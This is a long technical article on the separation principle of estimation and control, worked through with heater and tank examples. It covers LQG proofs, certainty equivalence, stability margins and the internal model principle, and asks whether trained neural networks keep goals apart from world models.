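# The separation principle of estimation and control, and whether goals can be separated from world models in trained networks

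## What would it mean to separate a goal from a model of the world?

The separation principle is a result in control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer systems such as furnaces, aircraft and power stations. It concerns controllers that cannot observe a system's condition exactly. Such a controller has to estimate that condition and choose an action that moves the system towards what its owner wants. For problems with linear dynamics, quadratic cost and Gaussian noise, an engineer can design a part for each job independently, and the two parts together will perform as well as any controller could.

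Brains and artificial neural networks face the same two jobs, but no engineer laid out their parts. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set by an automatic training procedure. It is an open question whether a trained network contains one part that tracks the world and another that holds the goal, and this question is easy to confuse with ones that control theory has already settled.

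### A heater with a noisy thermometer

Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, a textbook chapter, starts with a household furnace and its thermostat. A simplified version is enough to introduce the vocabulary. The temperature outside a room stays at 8 °C, and once an hour a controller reads a thermometer and decides how much heat to supply.

The *state* is the set of variables that, together with future actions and noise, determine how the environment develops. Here it is one number, the true temperature of the room. In a house with thick stone walls it would be at least two numbers, because warm walls keep heating the air after the heater stops. The *observation* is the thermometer reading, and the *action* is the amount of heat. Draughts and open doors add *noise* by changing the room's temperature, and the thermometer adds noise through measurement errors.

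An observation can be a poor guide to the state. Pearson retells a story about a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a thermometer reading below 300 degrees. During a routine inspection, the supervisor noticed that the batch was dangerously hot and found the worker holding the thermometer under the cold tap.

The *cost* is the quantity that defines the objective. Suppose the owner wants 20 °C and the cost of each hour is the square of the gap between the true temperature and 20, so a two-degree error has four times the cost of a one-degree error. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs improve by trial and error, usually speak of a *reward* to maximise instead of a cost to minimise. Murphy's survey of that field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), equates the control engineer's "plant" with the environment and the "controller" with the agent. A *policy*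 is the complete rule that determines the agent's next action from everything it has observed and done so far.

One natural way to build the heater's policy is in two steps. The first is an *estimator*, which turns past observations and actions into an estimate of the state. It needs knowledge of the system's dynamics and a record of past inputs and outputs, as syscop's course notes *Output Feedback Control* explain. Suppose the room loses a tenth of its temperature difference with the outside every hour. The last estimate was 18 °C, and since then the room should have lost 1 degree to the outside and gained 3 from the heater, so the estimator predicts 20 °C. The thermometer now reads 22 °C. Because the thermometer is imprecise, the estimator moves only a quarter of the way from the prediction towards the reading, and the new estimate is 20.5 °C.

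A *control law* then turns the estimate into an action. Without heating, a room at 20.5 degrees would cool to 19.25 in the next hour, so the control law supplies 0.75 degrees' worth of heat to bring it to 20. The lecture notes for the University of Illinois' *ECE 486 Control Systems* give this step in general form. If the controller can measure the state $x$ directly, it applies $u = -Kx$, where $u$ is the action and $K$ is a fixed multiplier (a matrix when there are several variables). Otherwise, it replaces $x$ with the estimate $\hat{x}$ and applies $u = -K\hat{x}$.

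Now the owner leaves for the weekend and turns the dial down to 17. The estimate is still 20.5, the forecast for an unheated room is still 19.25, and the heater stays off. The goal and the information about the world are separate in this machine, and someone who opened it could point to each.

### World models and goal representations

Researchers use "world model" in a narrower and a wider sense. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) use the narrower one: an approximation of the environment's transition function, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. The heater's cooling rule, together with the effect of its heating element, is a world model in this sense. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) use the wider sense in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* In their example, a network that drives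 a robot vacuum cleaner has a world model if a simple function can compute the robot's position on a floor plan from the network's internal activity, and if some further conditions rule out trivial cases. The network doesn't have to be able to predict where the robot would end up after a left turn. By this definition, the estimate of 20.5 could count as a world model on its own.

The wider meaning is the useful one for asking about goals, because choosing between actions requires some information about their consequences. In this sense, a *world model* is information inside an agent that can be used to predict the consequences of its actions.

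A *goal representation* is an internal variable that sets which outcomes the agent steers towards, and that can be changed to redirect the agent without changing its predictions. The dial on the heater is an example. *Dual Goal Representations* (2025) uses the phrase in another sense, and looks for a good way to encode a goal state to give a policy as input. The goal in such a system is easy to find because it is supplied from outside. Finding it is harder in a network with no goal input, whose goal, if it has one, must be somewhere in its weights and internal activity.

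Some researchers doubt that a goal and a model of the world can be separated this neatly in living creatures. The standard theory puts description in the state and evaluation in the reward, so a designer can specify the state first. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, propose instead that description and evaluation emerge together from the goal. A person who wants to cross a busy road needs to represent the crossing and the pedestrian signal, while the same person hailing a taxi needs to represent what kinds of vehicle are coming and whether they are free. On this view, the goal determines which distinctions enter the state. The proposal is a theoretical framework, and it applies less to the heater, where temperature is the only thing worth tracking at any setting, than to an agent that must choose what to track from a rich stream of experience.

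### Value depends on both

Reinforcement learning has a third quantity that looks much like a goal. The *value* of a state is the expected total reward from that state onwards under a given policy. Later rewards usually count for less. Murphy multiplies each successive reward by the next power of a discount factor between 0 and 1.

A simpler version of the heater example shows what this number depends on. The room is either cold or warm, and the policy is fixed. A cold room is warm an hour later with probability 0.5, and a warm room stays warm with probability 0.9. The owner assigns a reward of 1 to every warm hour and 0 to every cold one, and the discount factor is 0.9 per hour. The top row of the table gives the resulting values. The middle row gives the values with a window open, which lowers the two probabilities to 0.2 and 0.6. In the bottom row, the window is shut again, but the owner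 now wants to store wine in the room, so the reward goes to cold hours instead.

| Situation | Value of a cold room | Value of a warm room |
|---|---|---|
| Window shut, owner wants warmth | 7.0 | 8.6 |
| Window open, owner wants warmth | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| Window shut, owner wants cold | 3.0 | 1.4 |

The value of a cold room drops from 7.0 to 2.8 when an open window changes the dynamics, and from 7.0 to 3.0 when the reward changes. If a researcher found a variable inside a network that tracked this value and saw it fall to about 3, they could not tell from that number whether the goal or the dynamics had changed. So a value signal is not a goal representation in the sense above, even though an agent that picks high-value states will look as if it is pursuing a goal.

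It is possible to take value apart again, at least on paper. The *successor representation*, which the neuroscientist Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, is a table $M$ that lists, for every starting state, the expected discounted number of visits to every other state. Value is then a product,

$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s,s')\, r(s'),$$

where $r(s')$ is the reward in state $s'$. From a cold room with the window shut, the table contains 3.0 discounted cold hours and 7.0 discounted warm ones, and switching the reward from warm hours to cold ones just switches which of these numbers counts. *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (2026) describes this as factoring the dynamics from the goals, and gives the practical reason for it: an agent that has stored only the value function must relearn it from scratch when the reward changes, whereas an agent with the table can compute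 the new values at once.

The factoring is not entirely clean, because the table describes only one policy. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) points out that the best policy also changes with the reward, and that the successor representation alone does not straightforwardly give the new one. An owner who wants a cold room should stop heating it, which makes the figures of 3.0 and 7.0 wrong. If an agent learned its table while pursuing warmth, the table partly reflects that goal.

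### Training without assigned parts

The heater's designer decided which component would hold the estimate and which would hold the setpoint. Engineers used to divide up the functions of self-driving cars in a similar way. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical arrangement as a chain of modules: perception detects and classifies objects, prediction forecasts where they will go, planning picks a trajectory, and a control layer converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and braking. Engineers can debug or replace each module separately.

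The alternative is *end-to-end training*, which *Limits of End-to-End Learning* (Glasmachers, 2017) defines as applying gradient-based learning to a system as a whole. An early case is ALVINN, a road-following network from 1989. It used a single hidden layer of 29 units to turn a coarse camera image and laser range data into a steering direction (Kapse, 2026, *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*). Its builders did not assign any hidden unit to detect the edge of the road.

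To build an end-to-end heater, a programmer sets up a network with random weights that takes in thermometer readings and outputs an amount of heat. The programmer runs it in a simulated room for a day, adds up the cost, computes how a small change in each weight would have altered that total, and nudges every weight in the direction that lowers it. This cycle repeats, perhaps a million times, with one objective adjusting all the weights. The programmer never supplies a correct value for an internal temperature estimate or reserves a place for the setpoint. The figure 20 appears only in the cost function, which the finished heater doesn't use.

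Drawing the network as labelled blocks does not change this. A designer may intend one block for vision and another for decisions, but Glasmachers observes that nothing forces a block to learn its intended role and only that role, and that it is hard to check whether it has. A network could still learn such a division because it works well, even though training does not guarantee it. Some designs also impose a division from the start. Li and colleagues note that in much of model-based reinforcement learning, the designers decide where the world model sits.

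*Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) credits end-to-end training in cars with avoiding the compounded errors and lost information of modular chains. It also describes a significant drawback, the loss of interpretability, which complicates debugging, verification and safety guarantees.

That is also why researchers want to know whether a network's goal is stored in a separate part of the network. If it is, they could read the goal directly, check it before anyone relies on the system, and perhaps replace it while leaving the system's knowledge intact, as some have proposed for retargeting networks. Behaviour alone is a less reliable guide to the goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent that fails to reach the goal square in a grid world, although its moves are sensible given its mistaken beliefs about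 the grid. Similarly, a room may overheat because the setpoint is wrong or because the thermometer is broken.

### Three claims about separation

People who say that estimation and control "separate" may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

Saying that a goal is separate from a model of the world may be a claim about how people can solve a problem, namely by *separate design* of the two parts. One engineer builds the estimator without knowing the cost function, another builds the control law without knowing how noisy the observations are, and the combination works as well as anything they could have designed together.

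Separation may mean that the best policy has a *two-part form*. As a function from histories to actions, it equals an estimator that ignores the cost, followed by a control law. This leaves open how any device computes that function. Results about what a policy implies have the same limit. Richens and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, anyone with access to a sufficiently capable agent's policy can recover an approximate world model from it. The proof does not depend on the agent's architecture, so it cannot show that the model occupies a separate part of the agent.

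Or they may mean that the agent has a *two-part mechanism*, in which one part of the actual circuit, brain or network carries the estimate, another carries the goal, and either can be changed without changing the other. Reading or replacing a goal depends on this claim being true.

The heater's policy can be written as an estimator followed by a control law, but the mechanism that carries it out need not contain either part. As long as the outside stays at 8 °C and the heating element stays within its limits, the estimator and control law described earlier, with the dial at 20, always supply heat equal to 5.7 minus 0.225 times the current reading. A chip that stores only those two numbers would heat the room identically. It contains no temperature estimate and no setpoint, and its constant of 5.7 depends on both the owner's preferred temperature and the outside temperature. An engineer would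 have to lower the constant to about 4.7 for an owner who wanted 17 °C, and raise it to 6.1 if the outside temperature fell to 4 °C.

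## What does the separation principle prove?

The separation principle establishes separate design and the two-part form for a class of problems that engineers call linear-quadratic-Gaussian, or LQG. Stanford's *Linear Quadratic Stochastic Control with Partial State Observation* (2009), a set of lecture slides, defines the class with a handful of matrices. The state $x_t$, the action $u_t$ and the observation $y_t$ are lists of numbers that obey

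$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t, \qquad y_t = Cx_t + v_t.$$

The matrix $A$ describes how the state would develop if nobody acted, $B$ how actions push it, and $C$ what the sensors pick up. The noise $w_t$ disturbs the state and the noise $v_t$ disturbs the sensors. Both follow bell curves centred on zero, and neither depends on the actions or on earlier noise. Their covariance matrices, $W$ and $V$, measure how large they are. With a single variable, a covariance matrix is just a variance. The cost is

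$$J = E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\left(x_t^\top Qx_t + u_t^\top Ru_t\right) + x_N^\top Qx_N\right],$$

where $E$ is the average over all the noise. $Q$ sets the price of being away from the target, which sits at zero, and $R$ sets the price of effort. The controller has a record of every observation and action so far, but no access to $x_t$ itself.

The heater fits this form if we measure temperature as the difference from 20 °C, and heat as the difference from the 1.2 degrees an hour needed to hold the room there. Then $A = 0.9$, $B = C = Q = 1$, and $R = 0$ because heat costs the owner nothing.

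### Completing the square

Suppose first that the controller can see the state. Each action costs effort now and also moves the state somewhere from which the remaining cost is higher or lower. Apart from a constant for noise still to come, the lowest remaining cost from a state $x$ is itself quadratic, $x^\top P_tx$. An engineer finds $P_t$ by starting at the end, where $P_N = Q$, and working backwards:

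$$P_t = Q + A^\top P_{t+1}A - K_t^\top S_tK_t,$$
$$S_t = R + B^\top P_{t+1}B, \qquad K_t = S_t^{-1}B^\top P_{t+1}A.$$

This recursion is a *Riccati equation*, and $K_t$ is the control gain.

The next step is to take the cost of one step plus the expected remaining cost, for an arbitrary action, and complete the square in $u_t$:

$$x_t^\top Qx_t + u_t^\top Ru_t + E\left[x_{t+1}^\top P_{t+1}x_{t+1}\right]$$
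$$= x_t^\top P_tx_t + (u_t+K_tx_t)^\top S_t(u_t+K_tx_t) + \mathrm{tr}(P_{t+1}W).$$

Here $\mathrm{tr}$ is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. When these equations are added up over all the steps, most of the terms in $P$ cancel in pairs, leaving

$$J = E\left[x_0^\top P_0x_0\right] + \sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\mathrm{tr}(P_{t+1}W) + \sum_{t=0}^{N-1}E\left[(u_t+K_tx_t)^\top S_t(u_t+K_tx_t)\right].$$

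No action can change the first two terms, because the first depends on where the system starts and the second on the noise that will disturb it. The third is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative, and a controller with access to the state brings it to zero by choosing $u_t = -K_tx_t$. That controller is the *linear-quadratic regulator*, or LQR. For the heater, $K = 0.9$, so at 20.5 °C the heater supplies $1.2 - 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.75$ degrees' worth of heat, as before.

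A controller with noisy sensors can't make every square zero, since that would require $x_t$. Let $\hat{x}_t$ be the average value of $x_t$ given the history, and let $e_t = x_t - \hat{x}_t$ be the estimation error. Substituting $\hat{x}_t + e_t$ for $x_t$ produces two squares and a cross term. The cross term vanishes, because the history fixes both $u_t$ and $\hat{x}_t$, and given that history the error averages to zero. Each term of the third sum therefore becomes

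$$E\left[(u_t+K_t\hat{x}_t)^\top S_t(u_t+K_t\hat{x}_t)\right] + \mathrm{tr}(K_t^\top S_tK_t\Sigma_t),$$

where $\Sigma_t$ is the covariance of the estimation error. The first part is a control term, and $u_t = -K_t\hat{x}_t$ makes it zero. The second is the price of not knowing the state.

### Why the action leaves the error alone

That choice is optimal only if actions never affect $\Sigma_t$. Otherwise, it might be better to take a worse action now to get a better estimate later. *Linear Quadratic Problems*, a chapter of course notes from Polytechnique Montréal, compares two copies of the system to prove that actions have no effect on $\Sigma_t$.

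Both copies start in the same state and are subject to the same noise, but the controller acts on only one of them. Because the system is linear, the difference between their states is a sum of past actions, each multiplied by known matrices. The effect of the actions can therefore be subtracted from the controlled copy's sensor readings to recover the idle copy's readings. The two sets of readings contain the same information about the starting state and the noise, so the estimation errors are identical.

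In the heater example, adding enough extra heat to raise the true temperature by 3 degrees also raises the prediction and the next reading by 3 degrees, so the gap between the true and estimated temperatures does not change.

This completes the proof. As Polytechnique Montréal emphasises, the argument needs linear dynamics, linear sensors and quadratic cost, but it works for other noise distributions too. The G in LQG stands for Gaussian, but the proof doesn't need that assumption. Gaussian noise makes $\hat{x}_t$ simple to compute, and the error covariance then does not depend on the actual readings. With other noise, the average is still the right input to the control law, though it may be hard to compute.

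### Two gains and their inputs

The recipe is the *Kalman filter*, which predicts and corrects in the same way as the heater's estimator:

$$\hat{x}_{t+1} = A\hat{x}_t + Bu_t + L_{t+1}\left(y_{t+1} - C(A\hat{x}_t + Bu_t)\right).$$

The filter gain $L$ sets how far the estimate moves from the prediction towards the reading. Let $\tilde{\Sigma}_t$ be the error covariance just before the reading arrives and $\Sigma_t$ the covariance just after. They follow a second Riccati equation, which runs forwards from the initial uncertainty:

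$$L_t = \tilde{\Sigma}_tC^\top(C\tilde{\Sigma}_tC^\top + V)^{-1},$$
$$\Sigma_t = \tilde{\Sigma}_t - L_tC\tilde{\Sigma}_t, \qquad \tilde{\Sigma}_{t+1} = A\Sigma_tA^\top + W.$$

$K$ depends on the dynamics ($A$ and $B$) and the cost ($Q$ and $R$). $L$ depends on the dynamics ($A$), the sensors ($C$), the noise ($W$ and $V$) and the initial uncertainty. Two engineers can therefore calculate the gains independently.

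The engineers do share $A$, and the running filter also uses $B$ and the latest action to make its prediction, although its gain depends on neither. More importantly, the control gain mixes the cost with the dynamics, so the separation principle keeps the goal out of the estimator but does not isolate it in any other component.

### The gains in a one-variable system

The smallest useful example has $A = B = C = 1$:

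$$x_{k+1} = x_k + u_k + w_k, \qquad y_k = x_k + v_k.$$

Over a long run, the solutions to both Riccati equations settle to constants. The first equation becomes $P^2 = Q(R+P)$, with $K = P/(R+P)$. If the state weight and the effort weight are both 1, then $P^2 = P + 1$, so $P$ is 1.618 and $K$ is 0.618. The second becomes $\tilde{\Sigma}^2 = W(\tilde{\Sigma}+V)$, with $L = \tilde{\Sigma}/(\tilde{\Sigma}+V)$. This is the same equation with the noise variances in place of the weights, so if both variances are 1, $L$ is also 0.618.

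Suppose the estimate is 2. The control law chooses an action of −1.24, and the filter predicts that the state will be 0.76. If the next reading is 1.76, the estimate moves 0.618 of the way from the prediction to the reading, to 1.38, and the next action is −0.85. The control law leaves part of the deviation uncorrected because the objective penalizes effort, and the filter closes only part of the gap between prediction and reading because the sensor is noisy.

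The table shows what happens when one of the four numbers rises from 1 to 4. The last two columns split the average cost per step into the part that would remain if the state were visible and the part that estimation adds.

| Change | Control gain $K$ | Filter gain $L$ | Cost with a visible state | Added cost of estimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.618 | 1.618 | 0.618 |
| Effort weight $R = 4$ | 0.390 | 0.618 | 2.562 | 0.618 |
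| Measurement noise $V = 4$ | 0.618 | 0.390 | 1.618 | 1.562 |
| State weight $Q = 4$ | 0.828 | 0.618 | 4.828 | 2.472 |
| Process noise $W = 4$ | 0.618 | 0.828 | 6.472 | 0.828 |

A higher penalty on effort makes the controller gentler but doesn't change the filter, while a worse sensor changes the filter but not the controller. In the row for the state weight, the estimation errors are exactly as large as in the baseline, but each is penalized four times as heavily. The owner's preferences can therefore change the penalty for an error without changing the best estimate.

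The gain $K$ doesn't identify the goal any better than a value signal does. If the actuator becomes twice as strong ($B = 2$), $K$ drops from 0.618 to 0.414, even though the owner's goal hasn't changed.

### Separation and certainty equivalence

The LQG controller has two properties that people often confuse, separation and certainty equivalence. *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited* (Derpich and Yüksel, 2022) defines separation, in its general form, to mean that there is an optimal policy that uses the history only through the average state given that history. Certainty equivalence is stronger because it also requires the control law to be the one that would be optimal with a visible state and no process noise, with the estimate in place of the state.

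With a different cost function, a problem can have separation without certainty equivalence. Suppose a heater warms a room containing water pipes, and the cost is 1 for every degree above 5 °C and 9 for every degree below it. Without uncertainty, the heater should aim for 5 °C. If the forecast for the next hour has a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 1 degree, it should aim for 6.3 °C, which leaves a 10% chance that the room falls below 5 °C. If the standard deviation is 2 degrees, it should aim for 7.6 °C.

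The best estimator for this room is still the Kalman filter, which doesn't depend on the cost function. But the control law adds a safety margin, so its designer has to know how uncertain the forecast is. In the LQG problem, the two designs are fully independent because of certainty equivalence. Separation alone would only allow the estimator to be designed without knowing the cost function.

Under a common definition of certainty equivalence, the designer replaces every random quantity with its mean and solves the resulting problem. Van de Water and Willems (1981), in *The Certainty Equivalence Property in Stochastic Control Theory*, showed that this definition is ambiguous. Suppose a coefficient in the dynamics is equally likely to be 1 or 9, so its mean is 5. A designer could also describe the coefficient as the square of a number that is equally likely to be 1 or 3. That number has a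 mean of 2, so replacing it with its mean makes the coefficient 4. The two descriptions of the same system lead to different controllers.

To fix this, they average actions instead. For each possible outcome of the uncertainty, they find the action that would be best with full knowledge of that outcome, then average those actions given the observations. They prove that the LQG problem is certainty equivalent in this sense.

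### From economics to continuous time

Certainty equivalence came from economics. The lecture notes *Certainty equivalence* credit the term to a 1956 paper by Herbert Simon and a similar result to Henri Theil two years earlier. In *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*, Theil (1957) considered a policy maker who must act in several consecutive periods. Under certain conditions, the best first action is the one the policy maker would choose if every uncertain quantity equalled its mean. Hansen and Sargent, in *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”*, explain that when the dynamics are linear and the objective is quadratic, one can optimise as if the future were known and then substitute the best forecasts.

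Joseph and Tou introduced the separation of estimation and control to discrete-time engineering in 1961. Wonham's 1968 paper treated continuous time, where the controller observes and acts continuously. Georgiou and Lindquist recount in *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (2011) that his theorem covered more general costs than the quadratic one but needed many technical assumptions. One amounts to having as many independent sensors as state variables, which excludes many of the cases where an estimator is most useful.

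Georgiou and Lindquist also describe a gap in much of the early continuous-time literature. The proofs complete the square as above and then need $\Sigma$ to be independent of the control, which many simply assumed. This needs proof, even though the effect of past actions appears in both the true state and the estimate and so cancels. The estimate is an average given the observations, which depend on the control law, and a nonlinear law makes them non-Gaussian. A proof has to rule out that some nonlinear law gets more information out of the sensors than a linear one could.

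The problem does not arise in discrete time, because each action depends only on readings that have already arrived. The effects of the actions can therefore be removed one step at a time. The same is true in continuous time if the controller has a delay, however short. Without a delay, the observation and the action determine each other at the same instant. To avoid this difficulty, several textbooks prove the discrete result and then shrink the time step to zero, an argument that Georgiou and Lindquist call circular. They add that Kwakernaak and Sivan, in a widely used textbook, prove the principle only for linear control laws but claim that it holds "without qualification".

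Their own repair admits only control laws for which the feedback loop has exactly one solution for every possible course of the noise, and that solution never depends on future noise. Among all such laws, linear or not, the Kalman filter followed by the LQR gain is the unique optimum. They extend the theorem to noise with sudden jumps, where a nonlinear filter may have to compute the average. Their condition is hard to check, though, and they could not verify it for their own example, in which the state jumps up or down once at a random time. The gap in the proofs did not overturn the result, and it never affected digital controllers, which work in discrete steps.

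### What the proof assumes

Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, lists several changes that can tie estimation and control together again, among them nonlinear dynamics, limits on the action and a different pattern of information. The assumptions behind the standard result are these:

- The dynamics and the sensors are linear, and the noise does not depend on the action. The heater breaks this rule as soon as its owner turns the dial down to 17 °C, because the formula then asks for 2.25 degrees of cooling and a heater can only switch off. In some nonlinear systems, actions also affect how much the controller will find out.
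- The cost is quadratic, and the owner cares about its average. An owner with a special dread of rare, large losses may need a different estimator.
- The designer knows the model. If a unit of heat really warms the room by 1 degree and the filter's model has it as 0.9, every unit supplied adds 0.1 degrees to the error of the next prediction. The action then affects the estimation error, which the proof rules out.
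- There is one controller, with a complete record of its observations and actions. If someone else runs a second heater in the same room and keeps its settings private, the first controller cannot subtract their effect.
- The controller has enough internal variables. A Kalman filter carries an estimate of every state variable. A smaller controller has to leave something out, and what it can afford to leave out may depend on the cost.

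### Optimal, with no guaranteed margin for error

When the model is exact, engineers can also check the stability of the two parts separately. Lee shows this by writing the noise-free system in terms of the state and the estimation error. The error decays at a rate that depends on the filter gain but not the control gain, and the control gain then determines how the state settles. In the one-variable baseline, the error and the state each shrink to 0.382 of their previous size at every step.

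If the real actuator is stronger or weaker than the one in the model, this independence is lost. The filter mispredicts the effect of each action, so the action affects the estimation error, and the error affects the next action. The one-variable baseline stays stable until the actuator is six times as strong as in the model, but a much smaller mismatch can make larger systems unstable.

Engineers measure this tolerance with *stability margins*, the amounts by which the strength or timing of the feedback can change before the system becomes unstable. By the late 1970s they knew that a continuous-time LQR with a visible state always has certain margins, including a gain margin of 6 decibels, or roughly a factor of two in strength. Doyle (1978) showed in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* that no margins are guaranteed when a Kalman filter supplies the state.

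He proved it with a counterexample with two state variables, one actuator and one sensor. When its adjustable cost weight and process noise are both set to 1, the optimal controller fails to stabilize the system if the actuator is about 6% stronger or 8% weaker than in the model. Raising both values shrinks this tolerance toward zero. When both are 10,000, an actuator that is 0.01% too strong causes instability. The controller is still optimal for the modeled system, but it can fail on a real machine even when the difference between the two is too small to measure.

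Doyle concluded that designers have to test the margins of every LQG controller individually. He suggested improving the margins by designing the filter as if the system contained extra, fictitious noise. This gives up the best possible estimate to make the whole loop more robust. The noise figures then no longer describe the machine alone, and the filter's design again depends on the controller that will use it.

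## What must a regulator know about its environment?

The LQG proof assumes that the designer's model includes every influence on the system except noise that averages to zero. Many disturbances are steadier, like a leak in a tank or a crosswind that pushes an aircraft to one side for an hour. In 1976 Murray Wonham, who had earlier proved a separation theorem for continuous time, and Bruce Francis worked out what a controller needs to remove the effect of such a disturbance completely, even when the system differs somewhat from the designer's model.

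Their answer, for linear systems, is the *internal model principle*. The controller must act on the error, which is the gap between the regulated variable and its target, and the feedback loop must contain a copy of the dynamics that generate the disturbance. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) describes the principle as a standard backbone of robust control. The principle seems to prove that regulators contain a world model, but even the simplest case leaves open whether that model is independent of the goal.

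### A tank with a hidden inflow

Suppose a pump controls the water level in a tank, and groundwater seeps in at a constant rate that nobody has measured. The level obeys

$$x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) + d,$$

where $x$ is the level in centimetres, $u$ is what the pump adds each hour (negative when it removes water), and $d$ is the seepage. The owner wants the level at the setpoint $r$.

A *proportional* controller pumps in proportion to the error. If the target is $r = 0$, it applies $u = -Lx$. The level settles at $x = d/L$, where the pump removes water as fast as it seeps in. With $L = 0.5$ and 2 cm of seepage an hour, the tank stays 4 cm too full. The error can't disappear because the pump only removes water when the level is too high. A larger $L$ reduces the error, but once $L$ reaches 2, the corrections overshoot so far that the level never settles. The remaining error is therefore always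 more than half the hourly seepage.

An engineer who measured the seepage $d$ could subtract it by applying $u = -Lx - d$. This works perfectly if the pump delivers the expected flow. If the pump delivers 10% less, the tank stays 0.44 cm too full.

*Integral control* removes the offset without either figure. The controller keeps a running total of past errors,

$$z(k+1) = z(k) + x(k) - r,$$

and adds $-Gz$ to the action. The total stops changing only when $x = r$, so if the system settles at all, it settles on the target, whatever the seepage and the strength of the pump. (With the pump as specified, gains of $L = 0.5$ and $G = 0.1$ do make it settle.) When the error is zero, the integrator follows the rule $z(k+1) = z(k)$, which is also the rule for constant seepage, $d(k+1) = d(k)$. This is the copy that the principle requires. If the seepage rose and fell with the tide, the controller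 would need an oscillator with the tide's period.

The controller's proportional term can use the raw level or the error. With the raw level, $u = -Lx - Gz$ and the integrator settles at $(d - Lr)/G$. With the error, $u = -L(x-r) - Gz$ and the integrator settles at $d/G$.

| Situation | Resting $z$, raw level fed in | Resting $z$, error fed in |
|---|---|---|
| Seepage 2, setpoint 10 | −30 | 20 |
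| Seepage 2, setpoint 12 | −40 | 20 |
| Seepage 3, setpoint 10 | −20 | 30 |

If the controller is fed the error, its integrator's resting value depends only on the disturbance. If it is fed the raw level, the resting value also depends on the goal. But as long as the setpoint stays at 10, the two controllers are the same system with the zero point of $z$ shifted by 50, and they pump the same amount every hour if their starting values of $z$ differ by that offset. So whether the disturbance model also contains the setpoint depends on how someone describes the controller. The difference affects the tank only when the owner moves the setpoint. The controller that uses the error then changes its pumping at once, while the other adjusts only as its integrator drifts to a new value.

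### A force that the model leaves out

Some neuroscientists use LQG control as a model of how animals move. Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *Nonmodular architectures of cognitive systems based on active inference*, tested what happens to an LQG agent when something pushes it unexpectedly. They simulated a 1 kg block on a frictionless surface. The agent received noisy readings of position and velocity and had to bring the block to rest at a target point from five random starting conditions.

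The LQG agent managed this easily until the researchers added an external force that its model did not include. The agent then slowed the block but let it move away from the target, and its estimates became inaccurate.

Baltieri and Buckley compared it with an agent based on *active inference*, a theory in which perception and action both reduce a single measure of mismatch between sensations and the agent's model. The agent modelled a fictitious world in which a spring pulled the block towards the target and a damper slowed it. Its estimates were therefore biased towards where the spring would have put the block, and it acted to reduce the gap between those estimates and its sensor readings. The agent kept the block on target despite the force. They show that its control rule is equivalent to a PID controller, a common industrial design that responds to the error, its running total and its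 rate of change. The response to the running total cancelled the force.

They present the result as an argument against dividing perception from action. But the comparison doesn't isolate that division, because the active-inference agent had integral action and the LQG agent had no way to represent a steady force. They write that Kalman–Bucy filters, the continuous-time version of the Kalman filter, cannot estimate inputs. That is true when the filter's state leaves out the input, but engineers often add the unknown force to the state as another slowly changing variable, so that the filter can estimate it and the control law can subtract it. In the tank, such a filter would hold the level at exactly 10 cm even with the pump 10% too weak. Its estimate of the seepage would settle at 2.2 cm instead of 2, because it would also include the error in the pump model. This design rejects the disturbance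 even though the estimator doesn't use the setpoint.

The simulation is better evidence that a controller can work with its goal inside the estimator. The active-inference agent's estimates of position and velocity were very inaccurate even without the external force. They had to be inaccurate, because accurate estimates would have left the agent no mismatch to act on. To change the agent's target, a designer would have to change the model that produces the estimates. But the behaviour doesn't require this arrangement, since engineers usually build a PID controller by subtracting a setpoint from the reading.

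### The good regulator theorem

Six years before Francis and Wonham, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby made a broader claim in the title of their paper, *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. In their setting, a regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and the response together determine an outcome. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible, meaning that it minimizes the outcome's *entropy*.

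If a regulator gives different responses to the same state, and they lead to different outcomes, it could make the outcome more predictable by always giving the same response. So the simplest of the best regulators assigns a single response to each state. Conant and Ashby counted this assignment as a model of the system.

The proof does not fully support the title, for two reasons. First, it covers only regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex", as Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. Two responses may lead to the same outcome, and a regulator that picks between them at random does just as well, although it assigns no single response to the state. Second, Richens and colleagues object to the word "model" because a regulator may assign the same response to every state. For example, keeping a window shut in all weather keeps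 the rain out perfectly. This policy is mathematically a function of the weather, but it contains no information about the weather.

### What counts as a model?

Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, restate Hepburn and Wonham's later version of the principle without requiring linearity. They say that a small system models a larger one if a map from the larger system's states to the smaller system's states meets two conditions. The map must cover every state of the smaller system, and running the larger system for one step and then applying the map must give the same result as applying the map and then running the smaller system for one step.

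The version they examine rests on four assumptions:

- The environment runs on its own, unaffected by the controller, and the controller observes the full state of the plant, the thing it regulates.
- From any starting point, the whole system eventually reaches the target states and stays there.
- Once it is there, the controller's internal state develops without further influence from the plant.
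- Each state of the environment then occurs with exactly one state of the whole system.

The last assumption narrows what the controller models from the whole settled system, including the plant and itself, to the environment alone. Baltieri and colleagues find that assumption hard to motivate. They also note that many controllers keep reacting to noise after reaching a target range, which rules out the assumption that the controller runs on its own.

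Once the tank has settled, it satisfies all four assumptions, and either wiring counts as a model. With a setpoint of 10, a map that sends a seepage of 2 to $z = 20$ is consistent with how the system evolves over time, and so is one that sends it to $z = -30$. Under this definition, a model's values can therefore depend on the goal.

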